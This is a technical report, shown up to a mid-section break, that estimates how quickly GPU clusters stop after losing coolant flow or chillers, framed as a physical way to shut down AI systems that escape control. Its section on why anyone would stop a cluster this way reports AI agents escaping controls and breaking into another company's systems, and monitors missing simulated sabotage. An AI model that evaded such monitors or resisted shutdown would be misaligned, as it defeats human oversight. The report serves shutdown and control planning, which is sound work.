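# How quickly loss of cooling stops dense GPU clusters, and how it compares with cutting power

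## How AI data centers remove heat, and why cooling is considered as a way to stop them

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train and run artificial-intelligence models, together with the electrical plant that powers them and the cooling plant that carries their heat outdoors. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Racks, metal cabinets roughly the size of a tall refrigerator, hold the GPUs, and many racks wired together form a cluster. If cooling fails while the power stays on, the chips heat up, slow themselves down (thermal throttling) and, if they keep heating, switch off (thermal shutdown). The ride-through time is the time between the cooling failure and reaching a temperature limit. It can vary greatly between sites and depends heavily on which part of the cooling chain has failed.

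### Power in, heat out

Computers turn almost all the electricity they consume into heat. Current warms a chip's transistors and wiring as it meets resistance, and the chip neither stores the energy nor uses it to do mechanical work. The signals that leave a rack on its network cables carry away a negligible share of the energy. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts (kW) therefore gives off 100 kW of heat for as long as it runs, about as much as fifty household fan heaters. The industry calls a rack's power draw its rack density, and engineers use it to size both the power cables and the cooling.

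Most racks draw far less than 100 kW. Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, reported that typical densities are only now shifting toward 10 kW. Bizo and Davis, of the same institute, asked operators in 2026 about the densest rack they had deployed. For a quarter of operators it was below 10 kW, and for 13% it was 50 kW or more, up from 10% the year before.

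AI racks draw far more power than ordinary server racks. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells rack-scale systems in which 72 GPUs in one cabinet work as a single machine. It gives a full-rack density of 120 kW for the GB200 generation. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 190 and 230 kW for the successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Server makers give similar figures. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the liquid cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a draw of up to 240 kW.

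These machines are already in service. NVIDIA announced on November 17, 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. The next day, the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. NVIDIA's updated rack specification, MGX 1.2, allows up to 250 kW, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026).

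The next step is less certain. In March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's developer conference that a rack called Kyber would draw 600 kW, and DatacenterDynamics reported a planned launch in the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reports that an analyst firm now expects Kyber in 2028, though NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact. The figures to use for an estimate made in late 2026 are therefore 120 kW and about 230 kW.

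These figures are for a busy rack. In training, thousands of GPUs work in step and pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Mughees and colleagues note that facility power can fall within seconds from near full load toward an idle floor of 20% to 25%, then climb back just as fast. An operator who pauses every job during a cooling failure therefore removes perhaps three quarters of the heat, but the idle machines still need cooling for the rest.

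### From chip to outdoor air

Air cooling is the older method. Fans inside each server draw in cool air from one aisle and blow hot air into the next. Large air handlers collect the hot air, cool it by passing it over coils of chilled water, and recirculate it. This works well at 10 kW per rack but poorly at 100 kW. According to NVIDIA, air would have to be below freezing or move at close to gale speed to cool its 120 kW racks.

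Dense GPU racks use liquid cooling because a given volume of air can hold little heat. To remove 227 kW from a rack while warming by 10 °C, a water-based coolant has to flow at nearly 6 liters per second, which a pipe of modest width can carry. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow through the cabinet at about 19,000 liters per second.

Dense racks use direct-to-chip liquid cooling. Each processor sits under a cold plate, a metal plate with fine internal channels that carry the liquid. Heat conducts from the chip through the metal into the liquid. In the Vera Rubin generation, the liquid is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. It can enter the rack as warm as 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C.

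The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet containing pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the coolant's heat to a separate stream of water without mixing the two, and the pumps send the coolant back to the chips. This closed circuit between the chips and the CDU is called the rack loop. The separate water is part of the facility loop, which carries the heat out of the hall.

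Heat passes across the exchanger only if the facility water is cooler than the coolant. GIGABYTE rates its 1,800 kW unit at a 4 °C difference between the two, so coolant at 45 °C needs facility water no warmer than about 41 °C. The outdoor equipment has to supply water that cool in any weather.

The last step, heat rejection, takes several forms. Dry coolers are large finned coils with fans, like a car's radiator, and they cannot cool the water below the temperature of the outside air. Evaporative cooling towers can cool it further by evaporating some of it, so the site must keep supplying replacement water (make-up water). Chillers are refrigeration machines that use compressors to move heat from cool water into warmer surroundings, which uses a lot of electricity. NVIDIA also lists pumped-refrigerant systems, in which a refrigerant carries the heat to outdoor exchangers without large compressors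 inside the building.

Warm coolant makes dry coolers practical. NVIDIA says its 45 °C design can run on dry coolers alone in a suitable climate, and that some places would need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year. Supermicro's blueprint for the same rack uses cooling towers. Two clusters of identical machines can therefore stop for different reasons, such as hot weather if they rely on dry coolers or running out of water if they rely on cooling towers.

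One unit of that blueprint has 16 compute racks holding 1,152 GPUs, with 576 cold plates, four CDUs of up to 1.8 megawatts (MW) each and 5 MW of cooling towers, all within a 5 MW power budget (Supermicro, 2026). A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) campus would repeat that unit about two hundred times. Heat passes through fewer and larger pieces of equipment as it moves outward, so a blocked cold plate affects one processor module, a failed CDU can affect several racks, and a failed facility loop can affect everything attached to it.

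This layout can fail in two ways. In a loss of flow, coolant stops moving past the chips, so their heat builds up in the metal and the small amount of liquid around them. In a loss of heat rejection, coolant still circulates, but its heat no longer leaves the building fast enough, so all the water in the loops warms up. The second failure is normally slower because far more material absorbs the heat.

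Some liquid-cooled racks also need air cooling. NVIDIA describes earlier liquid-cooled servers as hybrids, with cold plates on the main processors and fans for everything else, whereas the Vera Rubin rack has no fans. A hall of hybrid racks needs both water and air cooling, and can fail if it loses either. Supermicro also plans "sidecar" units that let a Vera Rubin rack release its heat into room air where a building has no facility loop, so air handlers must still remove the heat from the hall.

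### Spare equipment and backup power

Operators expect parts to break, so they install spares. If a hall needs N pumps or chillers to carry its full load, an N+1 design has one extra, and a 2N design has two complete sets. GIGABYTE's CDU has two pumps, though one is enough, and two separate power feeds. In Supermicro's unit, three of the four CDUs could together carry 5.4 MW, more than the whole power budget, if the piping lets them share the load. Such spares protect against the failure of individual machines, but they help much less when one cause affects all the machines at once, such as extreme heat, a faulty control system or the loss of a shared water main.

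Electrical backup comes in two stages. When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, takes over at once but typically lasts only minutes. In that time, diesel or gas generators start and take over, and they can run for as long as they have fuel.

Computers are usually on the UPS, but chillers often are not, because compressors draw so much power that batteries for them would be large and expensive. When the grid fails at such a site, the computers keep producing heat while the chillers are off, until the generators are running and the chillers have completed their restart sequence. Careful designers put the CDU pumps on the UPS too, since a dense rack soon overheats without coolant flow. Anyone estimating ride-through therefore needs to know which machines are on which supply.

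Backup systems also mean that cutting a data center off from the grid does not necessarily stop it. On July 10, 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia led many data centers to move about 1,500 MW of demand onto their own backup systems, according to Mughees and colleagues. A similar fault in July 2026 took more than 3,000 MW off the grid. The grid lost the load, but the backup systems were meant to keep the computers running.

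### Why anyone would stop a cluster this way

People consider cutting cooling because of a wider worry about AI systems that act outside human control. If developers could no longer correct a model or shut it down with ordinary commands, an obvious next step would be to disable the hardware it runs on, which stops if it loses either power or cooling. Published proposals for doing this mostly concern power, chips and software, and cover cooling briefly, if at all.

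In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, assumes that an AI has spread, or soon will, across the world's computers and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer weighs three responses: detonating nuclear weapons in space to create an electromagnetic pulse that might disable electronics on the ground; shutting down the global internet; and building specialized AI programs to hunt down the rogue one. Vermeer chose them because they could conceivably reach the whole world and because the United States might carry them out alone at short notice.

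All three options have serious drawbacks. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations. Ordinary building materials would shield much of the equipment, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack. An internet shutdown would severely harm society and would probably be incomplete, and the hunter programs remain speculative. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread, and that planning has to happen before the crisis.

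Vermeer's paper expressly excludes localized measures, such as "cutting power to data centers", but calls them likely critical elements of an overall strategy. Cutting cooling to a single cluster is also a localized measure. Under Vermeer's assumption, such measures have limited effect, because stopping one building does little against a system with working copies in a hundred others. They are worth considering while the AI still runs on hardware that people can locate, or when it needs so much computing power that only a few sites could support it.

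*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does mention cooling, in a different setting. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It describes a standoff between states, which the three call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because their survival would be at risk. They would have the same motive if the state lost control of its AI.

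Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers. They name "datacenter chip-cooling systems or nearby power plants" as targets for the overt cyberattacks, and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They mention cooling again, alongside power, in a list of capabilities that states might develop. Neither passage includes an estimate of how long a cluster would run without cooling, or a comparison of the two targets.

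The strategy therefore offers little evidence on whether a cooling cut would work. It also concerns hostile states, whereas an operator or regulator with lawful authority over a site can give an order and send staff to carry it out. Two of its points still apply to lawful shutdowns. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only serve consumers, so they can spare the latter. They also mention a "joint off-switch" that several states would control.

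AI companies are working on software kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveyed that work in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since rebuilt its response system. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when it detects something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

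Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors detect sabotage. Axios reports that in a test of 40 simulated attacks, each run past the monitor ten times, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, for one request or for an entire company account. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only while they held a valid license.

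Each of these depends on software or chip-level controls that a capable AI might try to defeat, and Axios found that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. That uncertainty is the argument for keeping a physical measure in reserve. Axios also reports that the main difficulty with a physical measure is that a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, with "no single plug to pull".

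Whether a loss of cooling could serve as that reserve depends on four quantities, which an operator or planner can estimate for a given site. The first is time to halt, measured from the moment cooling fails to the end of useful computation. It can be longer than the ride-through time because a throttled chip is still computing. The second is completeness, the share of the cluster that stops. If the GPUs shut down but storage and ordinary servers keep running, the halt is incomplete, and the machines still running may be the ones that hold the model.

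Selectivity is the degree to which a loss of cooling affects only the target cluster and not other equipment on the same pipes. If one facility loop cools both the cluster and the servers holding a hospital's records, both lose cooling. Duration is the time until the cluster could compute again. It might be under an hour if the chips shut down unharmed and someone restores the flow, or weeks if equipment has to be replaced.

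## Estimating how long a rack runs after coolant stops flowing

When the pumps in a coolant distribution unit (CDU) stop, heat builds up in the metal and liquid around the chips until the chips reach a temperature limit. An operator can estimate how long this takes from the equipment's power, heat capacity and starting temperature. In a dense GPU rack at full load, the chips start to slow down after a few seconds to about half a minute. They probably switch off a minute or two later.

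### The heating rate

While coolant flows, it carries heat away as fast as the chips produce it, and the temperature holds steady. Without flow, nearly all the heat stays in the equipment, which warms at the rate

dT/dt = P / C

P is the power the equipment draws, in watts (joules per second). C is its heat capacity, the number of joules that warm it by one kelvin (K), a step the same size as one degree Celsius. dT/dt is the rise in temperature T per second. If the power stays constant, the time to reach a limit is

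time = C × margin / P

The margin is the gap between the limit and the temperature at the moment the flow stopped.

Power is easy to read from a meter, but heat capacity is harder to find. Many data center designers follow guidelines from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. In *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, ASHRAE said that engineers had published heat capacities for air-cooled servers but had not projected them for liquid-cooled ones.

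In *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, Sunkara (2026), an engineer at Oracle, took a heat capacity of 12,000 J/K from manufacturers' datasheets for a server with eight GPUs, including the cold plates, the copper pipework and the water inside. This is the heat capacity of about 31 kg of copper or a little under 3 liters of water. At 10 kW, the server warms by 10,000 / 12,000 = 0.83 K per second and uses up a 30 K margin in 36 seconds. The table applies the same heat capacity to other powers and margins.

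| Server power | Heating rate | Time to use up 16 K | 30 K | 45 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kW | 0.21 K/s | 77 s | 144 s | 216 s |
| 5 kW | 0.42 K/s | 38 s | 72 s | 108 s |
| 10 kW | 0.83 K/s | 19 s | 36 s | 54 s |
| 15 kW | 1.25 K/s | 13 s | 24 s | 36 s |

The 16 K column matches Sunkara's model, in which the controller aims for 62 °C and the GPUs throttle at 78 °C. The 2.5 kW row roughly represents a 10 kW server whose jobs an operator has paused. The times in that row are too short because the formula ignores heat that escapes through the chassis into the room. By Sunkara's figures, a server at 78 °C in a 22 °C room loses about 700 W this way, which is about 7% of the heat produced at 10 kW but about 28% at 2.5 kW.

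*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) applies the same formula to computers in space. A 25 kg module drawing 5 kW, with a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per kelvin, warms by 0.4 K per second and uses up a 25 K margin in about a minute. The module has almost the same total heat capacity as Sunkara's server but draws half the power, so it heats about half as fast.

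The same arithmetic gives an estimate for a whole rack. If each GPU in a GB200 rack accounts for the same heat capacity as in Sunkara's server, 1,500 J/K, the rack's 72 GPUs provide 108,000 J/K. The server maker QCT lists 115 kW of heat going into the rack's liquid and another 17 kW into the air. If the liquid stops and the fans keep running, the rack warms by about 1.1 K per second and uses up a 30 K margin in 28 seconds. With the same heat capacity, a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW would take 14 seconds. The newer rack might contain more metal, which would lengthen that time, but its heat capacity would have to double to match the GB200 rack's time.

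### Why the chip heats before the rest of the server

These estimates assume that heat spreads instantly from the chips through the whole server, keeping every part at the same temperature. In practice, moving coolant spreads most of the heat. Once it stops, heat builds up in the chip and its cold plate while the rest of the server stays cooler, so the chip reaches its temperature limit sooner than the formula predicts.

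The chip is also hotter than the coolant before the flow stops. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), which extends a widely used building simulation program, calculates the chip's temperature as the coolant supply temperature plus the heat multiplied by a thermal resistance. Thermal resistance is the temperature difference needed to move each watt of heat from the chip into the liquid. JetCool's *Understanding the Real Impact of Thermal Management on GPU Reliability* gives 0.013 °C per watt for the company's own cold plate on a GB200, and *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) lists 1,200 W for each GPU of that generation. At those values, the chip is about 16 °C hotter than the coolant, or at 61 °C with coolant at 45 °C. An operator who measured the margin from the coolant temperature would overestimate it by about 16 °C.

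JetCool's figure is for a good cold plate, and other designs will run hotter. Better plates can bring only limited improvement. Dustin Demetriou, who chairs ASHRAE's subcommittee on IT equipment, said in the 2025 ASHRAE Journal podcast *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 2* that the main thermal resistance is now in the stacked layers of the chip package. ASHRAE has therefore added 20 °C and 25 °C coolant classes to its guidelines. Cooler coolant gives a site more margin, so two racks of the same model can have different ride-through times if their coolant temperatures differ.

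A model with two masses comes closer to what happens. Let C₁ be the heat capacity of the chip, its cold plate and the liquid trapped there, and C₂ that of everything else in the server. T₁ and T₂ are their temperatures, and R is the thermal resistance between them once the flow has stopped:

C₁ × dT₁/dt = P − (T₁ − T₂) / R

C₂ × dT₂/dt = (T₁ − T₂) / R

In the first equation, the near mass gains all the chip's power and loses the heat that passes to the far mass. In the second, the far mass gains only that heat. If the two masses are at about the same temperature when the coolant stops flowing, almost no heat passes between them at first, so the chip and plate start warming at P / C₁, much faster than the single-lump rate of P / (C₁ + C₂).

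One 1,200 W GPU's share of the server's heat capacity is 1,500 J/K. This example assumes that 400 J/K of that is close to the chip, about what 0.6 kg of copper and 40 milliliters of water would hold, and the other 1,100 J/K is elsewhere. The single-lump formula gives 38 seconds to use up a 30 K margin. If no heat flows between the two masses, the time falls to 10 seconds. With a thermal resistance of 0.1 K per watt between them, it is still only 11 to 12 seconds, because it takes about half a minute for much heat to cross.

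The split between near and far mass is a guess, and an operator would have to get the real figures from the manufacturer or a test. Still, most of a server's metal does little to delay the first throttling. It matters more afterwards, when the chip has cut its power and heat has had time to spread. For a first estimate, the single-lump time is an upper limit on how long the chips can run at full speed, and the time for the near mass alone is a cautious lower estimate.

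### Alarm, throttling and shutdown

Sensors usually detect the failure before the chips overheat. QCT's cooling unit for a GB200 rack monitors coolant level, pressure and temperature, and has two leak detectors. But an alarm helps only if it starts a spare pump or makes the machines draw less power in time.

Controls that respond to rising temperature are often too slow. Sunkara estimates that 30 to 50 seconds pass between a temperature change and the valve finishing its movement, which is longer than many of the times calculated above. Some AI jobs go from idle to full power in two or three seconds. In Sunkara's simulation of six eight-GPU servers on one CDU, a 40-second delay left the servers above their throttling temperature 45% of the time, even with the pumps working normally. Turyshev concludes that hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, and that moving the work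 to other machines takes too long to protect the chips.

GPUs have their own, faster protection, called thermal throttling. A GPU that gets too hot lowers its clock speed and voltage until its temperature returns to a safe range (Lu, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *ETCInfer*).

Throttling can stop the temperature rise only if enough heat escapes without coolant flow. At 78 °C, Sunkara's server loses 700 W to the room, or less than 90 W per GPU. The A100, an older NVIDIA chip, idles at about 80 W, so eight idle A100s could stay just below the throttling temperature without coolant flow. But if a newer 10 kW server idles at 20% to 25% of full power, the range that Mughees and colleagues report for whole facilities, it still produces 2,000 to 2,500 W, far more than 700 W.

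Such a server would keep warming even if throttling cut its power to idle. With Sunkara's figure for heat capacity, it would warm by another 10 K in roughly 70 to 100 seconds, and would then shut down if its shutdown limit is about 10 K above its throttling limit. A server whose chips throttle less would shut down sooner. On these assumptions, a modern GPU server cannot keep running indefinitely at reduced speed after a complete loss of flow, although an older or lightly loaded one might.

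Published temperature limits for current accelerators are incomplete. For the GB200 rack, QCT gives maximum coolant temperatures of 45 °C entering and 65 °C leaving, but the chips are hotter than the coolant. For the later GB300, the personal blog manishklach says the GPU's memory throttles at 95 °C, which is weak evidence for a limit that NVIDIA sets. Sunkara's 78 °C limit is an input to a simulation. ASHRAE chose 80 °C to represent the throttling point in tests that use heaters instead of chips.

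None of these is a shutdown limit. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, can display an installed GPU's slowdown and shutdown thresholds, and an operator making a serious estimate should use those. The choice of limit matters because a chip that starts at 61 °C has 17 K of margin with a limit of 78 °C but 34 K with a limit of 95 °C.

### What happened when researchers stopped the pumps

The most detailed measurements come from a Binghamton University study, *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017). The researchers fitted cold plates to the processors of 14 servers in one rack, with two pumps in series circulating a mix of water and propylene glycol. They let the system settle, switched both pumps off and recorded the chips' temperature, power and workload. The building's water kept flowing, so the test isolated a loss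 of flow in the rack loop.

The hottest servers had processors rated at 160 W that throttled at 87 °C. With coolant at 45 °C, servers at full load began to throttle 23 seconds after the pumps stopped, and those at 25% load began after 56 seconds. With coolant at 20 °C, the times were 34 seconds at full load and 82 seconds at 25% load. Servers with 80 W processors did not throttle during a 60-second stop.

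As the chips warmed, they also drew more power, because hot transistors leak more current. At full load, the increase was 6% with warm coolant and 7.5% with cool coolant. The basic formula assumes constant power, so it slightly overstates the running time. Once the processors throttled, their power fell and their temperature leveled off. Alkharabsheh and colleagues restarted the pumps before the heat could damage anything, so they did not measure the time to shutdown.

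Their results for idle servers are inconsistent. They list throttling times of 305 and 353 seconds but also write that idle servers did not throttle. In a separate trial, they removed the work from a server after the pumps failed, and the chip stayed within safe limits, which supports the second statement. An operator who stops the jobs quickly enough may therefore prevent a thermal shutdown on machines of this kind and keep them ready to compute again.

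The full-load result gives a rough check on the formula. The processor drew about 140 W and started at 61 °C, so it had 26 K of margin and used it up in 23 seconds. That implies an effective heat capacity of about 125 J/K, equal to that of a third of a kilogram of copper. This is much less than the heat capacity of a whole server, which fits the view that only the metal near the chip absorbs much heat at first. The formula is less accurate when the coolant temperature changes. If the chip also started 25 K cooler with the 20 °C coolant, its margin roughly doubled, and the formula predicts about 45 seconds, but the researchers measured 34.

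Sellers and designers of cooling equipment usually quote shorter times. Introl's *Liquid Cooling vs Air* (2025), a guide from a GPU system installer, gives "less than 10 seconds" of ride-through for direct-to-chip cooling at full load but names no test. In *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, James Wild of the engineering consultancy Cundall writes that equipment may throttle or shut down within seconds if it has neither backup pump power nor stored cooling. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) also estimates "seconds" for ordinary cold plates after a pump failure.

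These claims are compatible with the Binghamton test because the chips are so different. A 1,200 W GPU would use up a 26 K temperature margin in under 3 seconds if the metal around it had a heat capacity of only 125 J/K. To last 10 seconds, it would need about 460 J/K close to the chip, nearly four times what the Binghamton processor had. Cold plates for large GPUs are bigger than those for small processors, so about 10 seconds is a believable estimate for a full-power GPU running on warm coolant.

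ASHRAE estimates that liquid-cooled servers run for about 30 seconds after losing cooling, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled ones. Its liquid-cooled figure comes from the Binghamton test, so it does not independently confirm that test's result. Tom Davidson, an engineer who helped write ASHRAE's research call, said on the 2025 podcast that processors had since reached 750 W, nearly five times the power of those in the test. To fill this gap, ASHRAE wants a project that would test at least four high-power servers, or simulators of them, with coolant between 20 °C and 50 °C, and cut the flow by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. ASHRAE scheduled the project to start in April 2026 at the earliest.

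### Spare pumps, backup power and immersion cooling

Losing one pump is much less serious than losing all of them. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off one of their two pumps, the flow fell by 32% and the chip warmed only from 61.1 °C to 61.8 °C. However, their rack had spare flow because it held 14 servers on a system built for up to 42. They expected a full rack to stay below its throttling temperature too.

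A GB200 rack has less margin. At QCT's maximum flow of 130 liters per minute, 115 kW warms the coolant by about 13 °C, so liquid entering at 45 °C leaves at 58 °C. Cutting the flow by 32% would raise the outlet temperature to the limit of roughly 65 °C, and halving the flow would raise it past 70 °C. A rack with cooler coolant or a lighter load could lose more flow before reaching the limit.

Manufacturers therefore build in spare pumps. QCT's cooling unit has three pumps but needs only two, and staff can replace one while the others run. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) lists a 250 kW CDU with two replaceable pumps and a spare power supply. The data center operator NTT told the trade outlet DatacenterDynamics (DCD) that it installs one more CDU than it needs and can isolate a leaking section of pipe and switch to a second loop.

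Some AI clusters may have less protection than this. Jacqueline Davis of Uptime Institute told DCD that liquid cooling suppliers have tended to rely on durable parts rather than duplicate ones. Their customers mostly ran scientific computing and AI training, where an interruption does not immediately take down a service or reduce revenue. Davis also suggested that smaller GPU cloud companies might risk running their chips hotter for now to finish training models quickly. An operator estimating ride-through has to look at the actual installation, because the rack model alone is not enough to determine how many pumps must fail before the flow stops.

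Spare pumps do not help if all the pumps lose power together. Pumps that are not on the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) stop when the grid fails and stay off until the generators start, which can take up to a minute, according to Davis and Bizo. An air-cooled hall can usually keep running through that gap, but a rack with cold plates cannot, so its computers can stop from overheating even while they have battery power. Alkharabsheh and colleagues recommended connecting the rack-loop pumps to the UPS for this reason.

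Pumps need little backup power compared with the machines they cool. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* pairs a UPS rated at 90 to 120 kVA (roughly 100 kW, or 2% to 3% of the heat load) with three CDUs serving 4 MW of equipment. With the pumps on batteries, the coolant keeps moving through a grid failure and spreads the heat into the water of the loops, which takes longer to warm. Vertiv, which sells these units, warns that 30 seconds without cooling can permanently damage a chip. The Binghamton processors throttled before that point and leveled off, but they were far less powerful.

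According to DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, ASHRAE advises operators to combine several of these measures: adding heat capacity, keeping the coolant moving during the switch to spare equipment, and planning to move work elsewhere within the shortest time to throttling. Moving work that quickly is hard for a GPU rack with a margin of 10 or 20 seconds, and Turyshev would not rely on it at all to protect the chips.

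A few cold plates can still cool a chip with air when the coolant stops flowing. StorageReview's *High Performance Leak Free Liquid Cooling* describes plates from the manufacturer Chilldyne that can come with metal fins, so the server's fans speed up and keep cooling the chip. With these plates, the assumption that almost no heat leaves after the flow stops is wrong. The fins cannot help a fanless rack such as the Vera Rubin, and at 1,200 W per GPU, air would probably support only reduced power.

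Some other liquid systems last longer than ordinary cold plates. In two-phase cold plates, the coolant absorbs a lot of heat as it boils on the chip. Davis and Bizo estimate that these systems last 30 to 60 seconds after the pumps fail, because the liquid already in the plate keeps boiling. Immersion cooling puts the whole server in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Servers that share a large tank can run for minutes, and often for tens of minutes if only the cooling loses power and either the load is light or the liquid starts at a moderate temperature. Servers sealed in individual cases with a small pool of liquid have only seconds.

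The heating-rate formula accounts for the difference. A tank holding 1,000 liters of a typical oil has a heat capacity of about 1.6 million J/K, so 100 kW of servers warm it by 0.06 K per second, or 30 K in 8 minutes. Nearly all of the oil absorbs heat from the start because it touches every component and circulates by itself as it warms. A cluster immersed in oil could keep computing at full speed long after a rack with cold plates had shut down.

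## Estimating how long a hall runs without chillers or heat rejection

If the chillers or outdoor coolers stop while the pumps still work, the chips' heat spreads through all the water in the loops. A large hall may keep running for several minutes on the water in its pipes, and for half an hour or more if it has a big storage tank.

### The water as a heat store

It takes 4,186 joules to warm one kilogram of water by one kelvin, a quantity known as its specific heat. The heat capacity of the loops is roughly the mass of their water multiplied by this number, so the formula for a single rack becomes:

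time = water mass × specific heat × allowed rise / heat load

A hall with a heat load of 10 MW and 50 tonnes of circulating water that can warm by 10 K runs for about 3.5 minutes. The water can absorb 50,000 × 4,186 × 10 joules, or about 2.1 billion joules, and the chips produce 10 million joules per second, so the water reaches its limit in 209 seconds. With 500 tonnes, the hall runs for about 35 minutes. That much water would fill a tank 8 meters wide and 10 meters tall.

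An operator who does not know the mass of water can estimate it from the hall's cooling capacity. An article on cooling failures in the trade magazine Engineered Systems assumed 10 gallons of chilled water per ton of cooling capacity, or about 38 liters for every 3.5 kW. At that ratio, a 10 MW hall would hold about 108 tonnes of water and run for 7.5 minutes.

The allowed temperature rise depends on whether the limit is the rack's coolant rating or the point at which the chips throttle. A GB200 rack's 45 °C coolant limit requires facility water no warmer than about 41 °C, so water normally supplied at 31 °C can warm by 10 K before the rack exceeds its rating. The chips probably throttle later. With the cold plate and 78 °C throttling point used in the previous section, the water could warm by another 17 K, and the 50-tonne hall would run for over 9 minutes before the chips slowed down. If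 the hall already supplies coolant at 45 °C, the coolant can warm by only 17 K before the chips throttle, which takes about 6 minutes.

The formula assumes that all the water warms evenly, but in a real loop the water reaching the racks stays cool for a while and then warms suddenly. If the racks normally warm the water by 10 K, 50 tonnes takes 3.5 minutes to go around once. With half of it on the supply side, the racks receive water at the normal temperature for about 1.75 minutes, and then water 10 K warmer. The supply water would exceed a limit of 9 K above normal at that moment, but would take more than 5 minutes to exceed a limit of 11 K.

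Wild and colleagues at Cundall modeled a chilled-water network after a power failure and found that the chillers closest to the load received warm water sooner than those in the middle of the ring.

Water extends the run time only if it keeps moving past the heat exchanger. If the facility-loop pumps stop and only the rack-loop pumps run, the heat stays in the rack loop, which usually holds much less water. In *Designing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 column for mechanical engineers, Sty writes that designers size the rack-loop piping to slow temperature rises and sometimes add a small tank. Absorbing one minute of heat from a 227 kW rack with a 10 K temperature rise would take about 325 liters of water.

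ASHRAE wants its planned research project to test this failure. The rack loop would have tanks with one, two or three minutes of storage, and the researchers would stop the facility pumps for 75, 150 and 225 seconds. They would measure how the servers heat up and how they recover.

### Losing only some of the chillers

If some chillers keep running, the water absorbs only the heat they fail to remove:

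time = water mass × specific heat × allowed rise / (heat load − heat still removed)

Suppose the 10 MW hall has five chillers that can each remove 2.5 MW, so that one is a spare.

| Chillers still running | Heat left in the water | Time with 50 tonnes | Time with 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | none | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 2.5 MW | 14 min | 2 h 20 min |
| 2 | 5 MW | 7 min | 70 min |
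| 1 | 7.5 MW | 4.7 min | 47 min |
| 0 | 10 MW | 3.5 min | 35 min |

Load shedding affects how long the hall can run as much as the number of chillers does. With three chillers running, the operator can keep the hall running indefinitely by cutting the load by a quarter. If the idle machines draw 20% to 25% of full power, a single chiller can cool the whole paused cluster. With no chillers, pausing every job at the start extends the running time from 3.5 minutes to at least 14.

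Unlike chillers, dry coolers give off more heat as the water gets hotter relative to the outside air. Suppose the water is normally 20 K hotter than the air. If a quarter of the coolers fail, the rest can reject the full heat load once the water is about 27 K hotter than the air, so it settles about 7 K above its usual temperature, within the 10 K allowance. If half fail, the water would have to get 20 K hotter than usual. With 50 tonnes of water, it would exceed the 10 K allowance after nearly 10 minutes.

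A simulation in the trade magazine Mission Critical shows the same contrast between partial and total failure. The simulated room had 60 racks, 315 kW of heat and four air-cooling units. When two units stopped, temperatures at four monitored points leveled off within two minutes, although one aisle became much hotter because air from a working unit rushed past the aisle's floor vents. When all four units stopped, the temperatures kept rising.

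Partial cooling can keep an air-cooled hall running for hours. After Hurricane Sandy cut power to Lower Manhattan in 2012, the operator zColo had generator trouble and shut down part of its cooling to keep the computers on. According to Engineered Systems, the hall passed 38 °C while staff brought in fans, opened windows and turned off some equipment. About four hours later the temperature had stabilized between 35 °C and 38 °C, and no customer lost service.

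### What studies of air-cooled halls found

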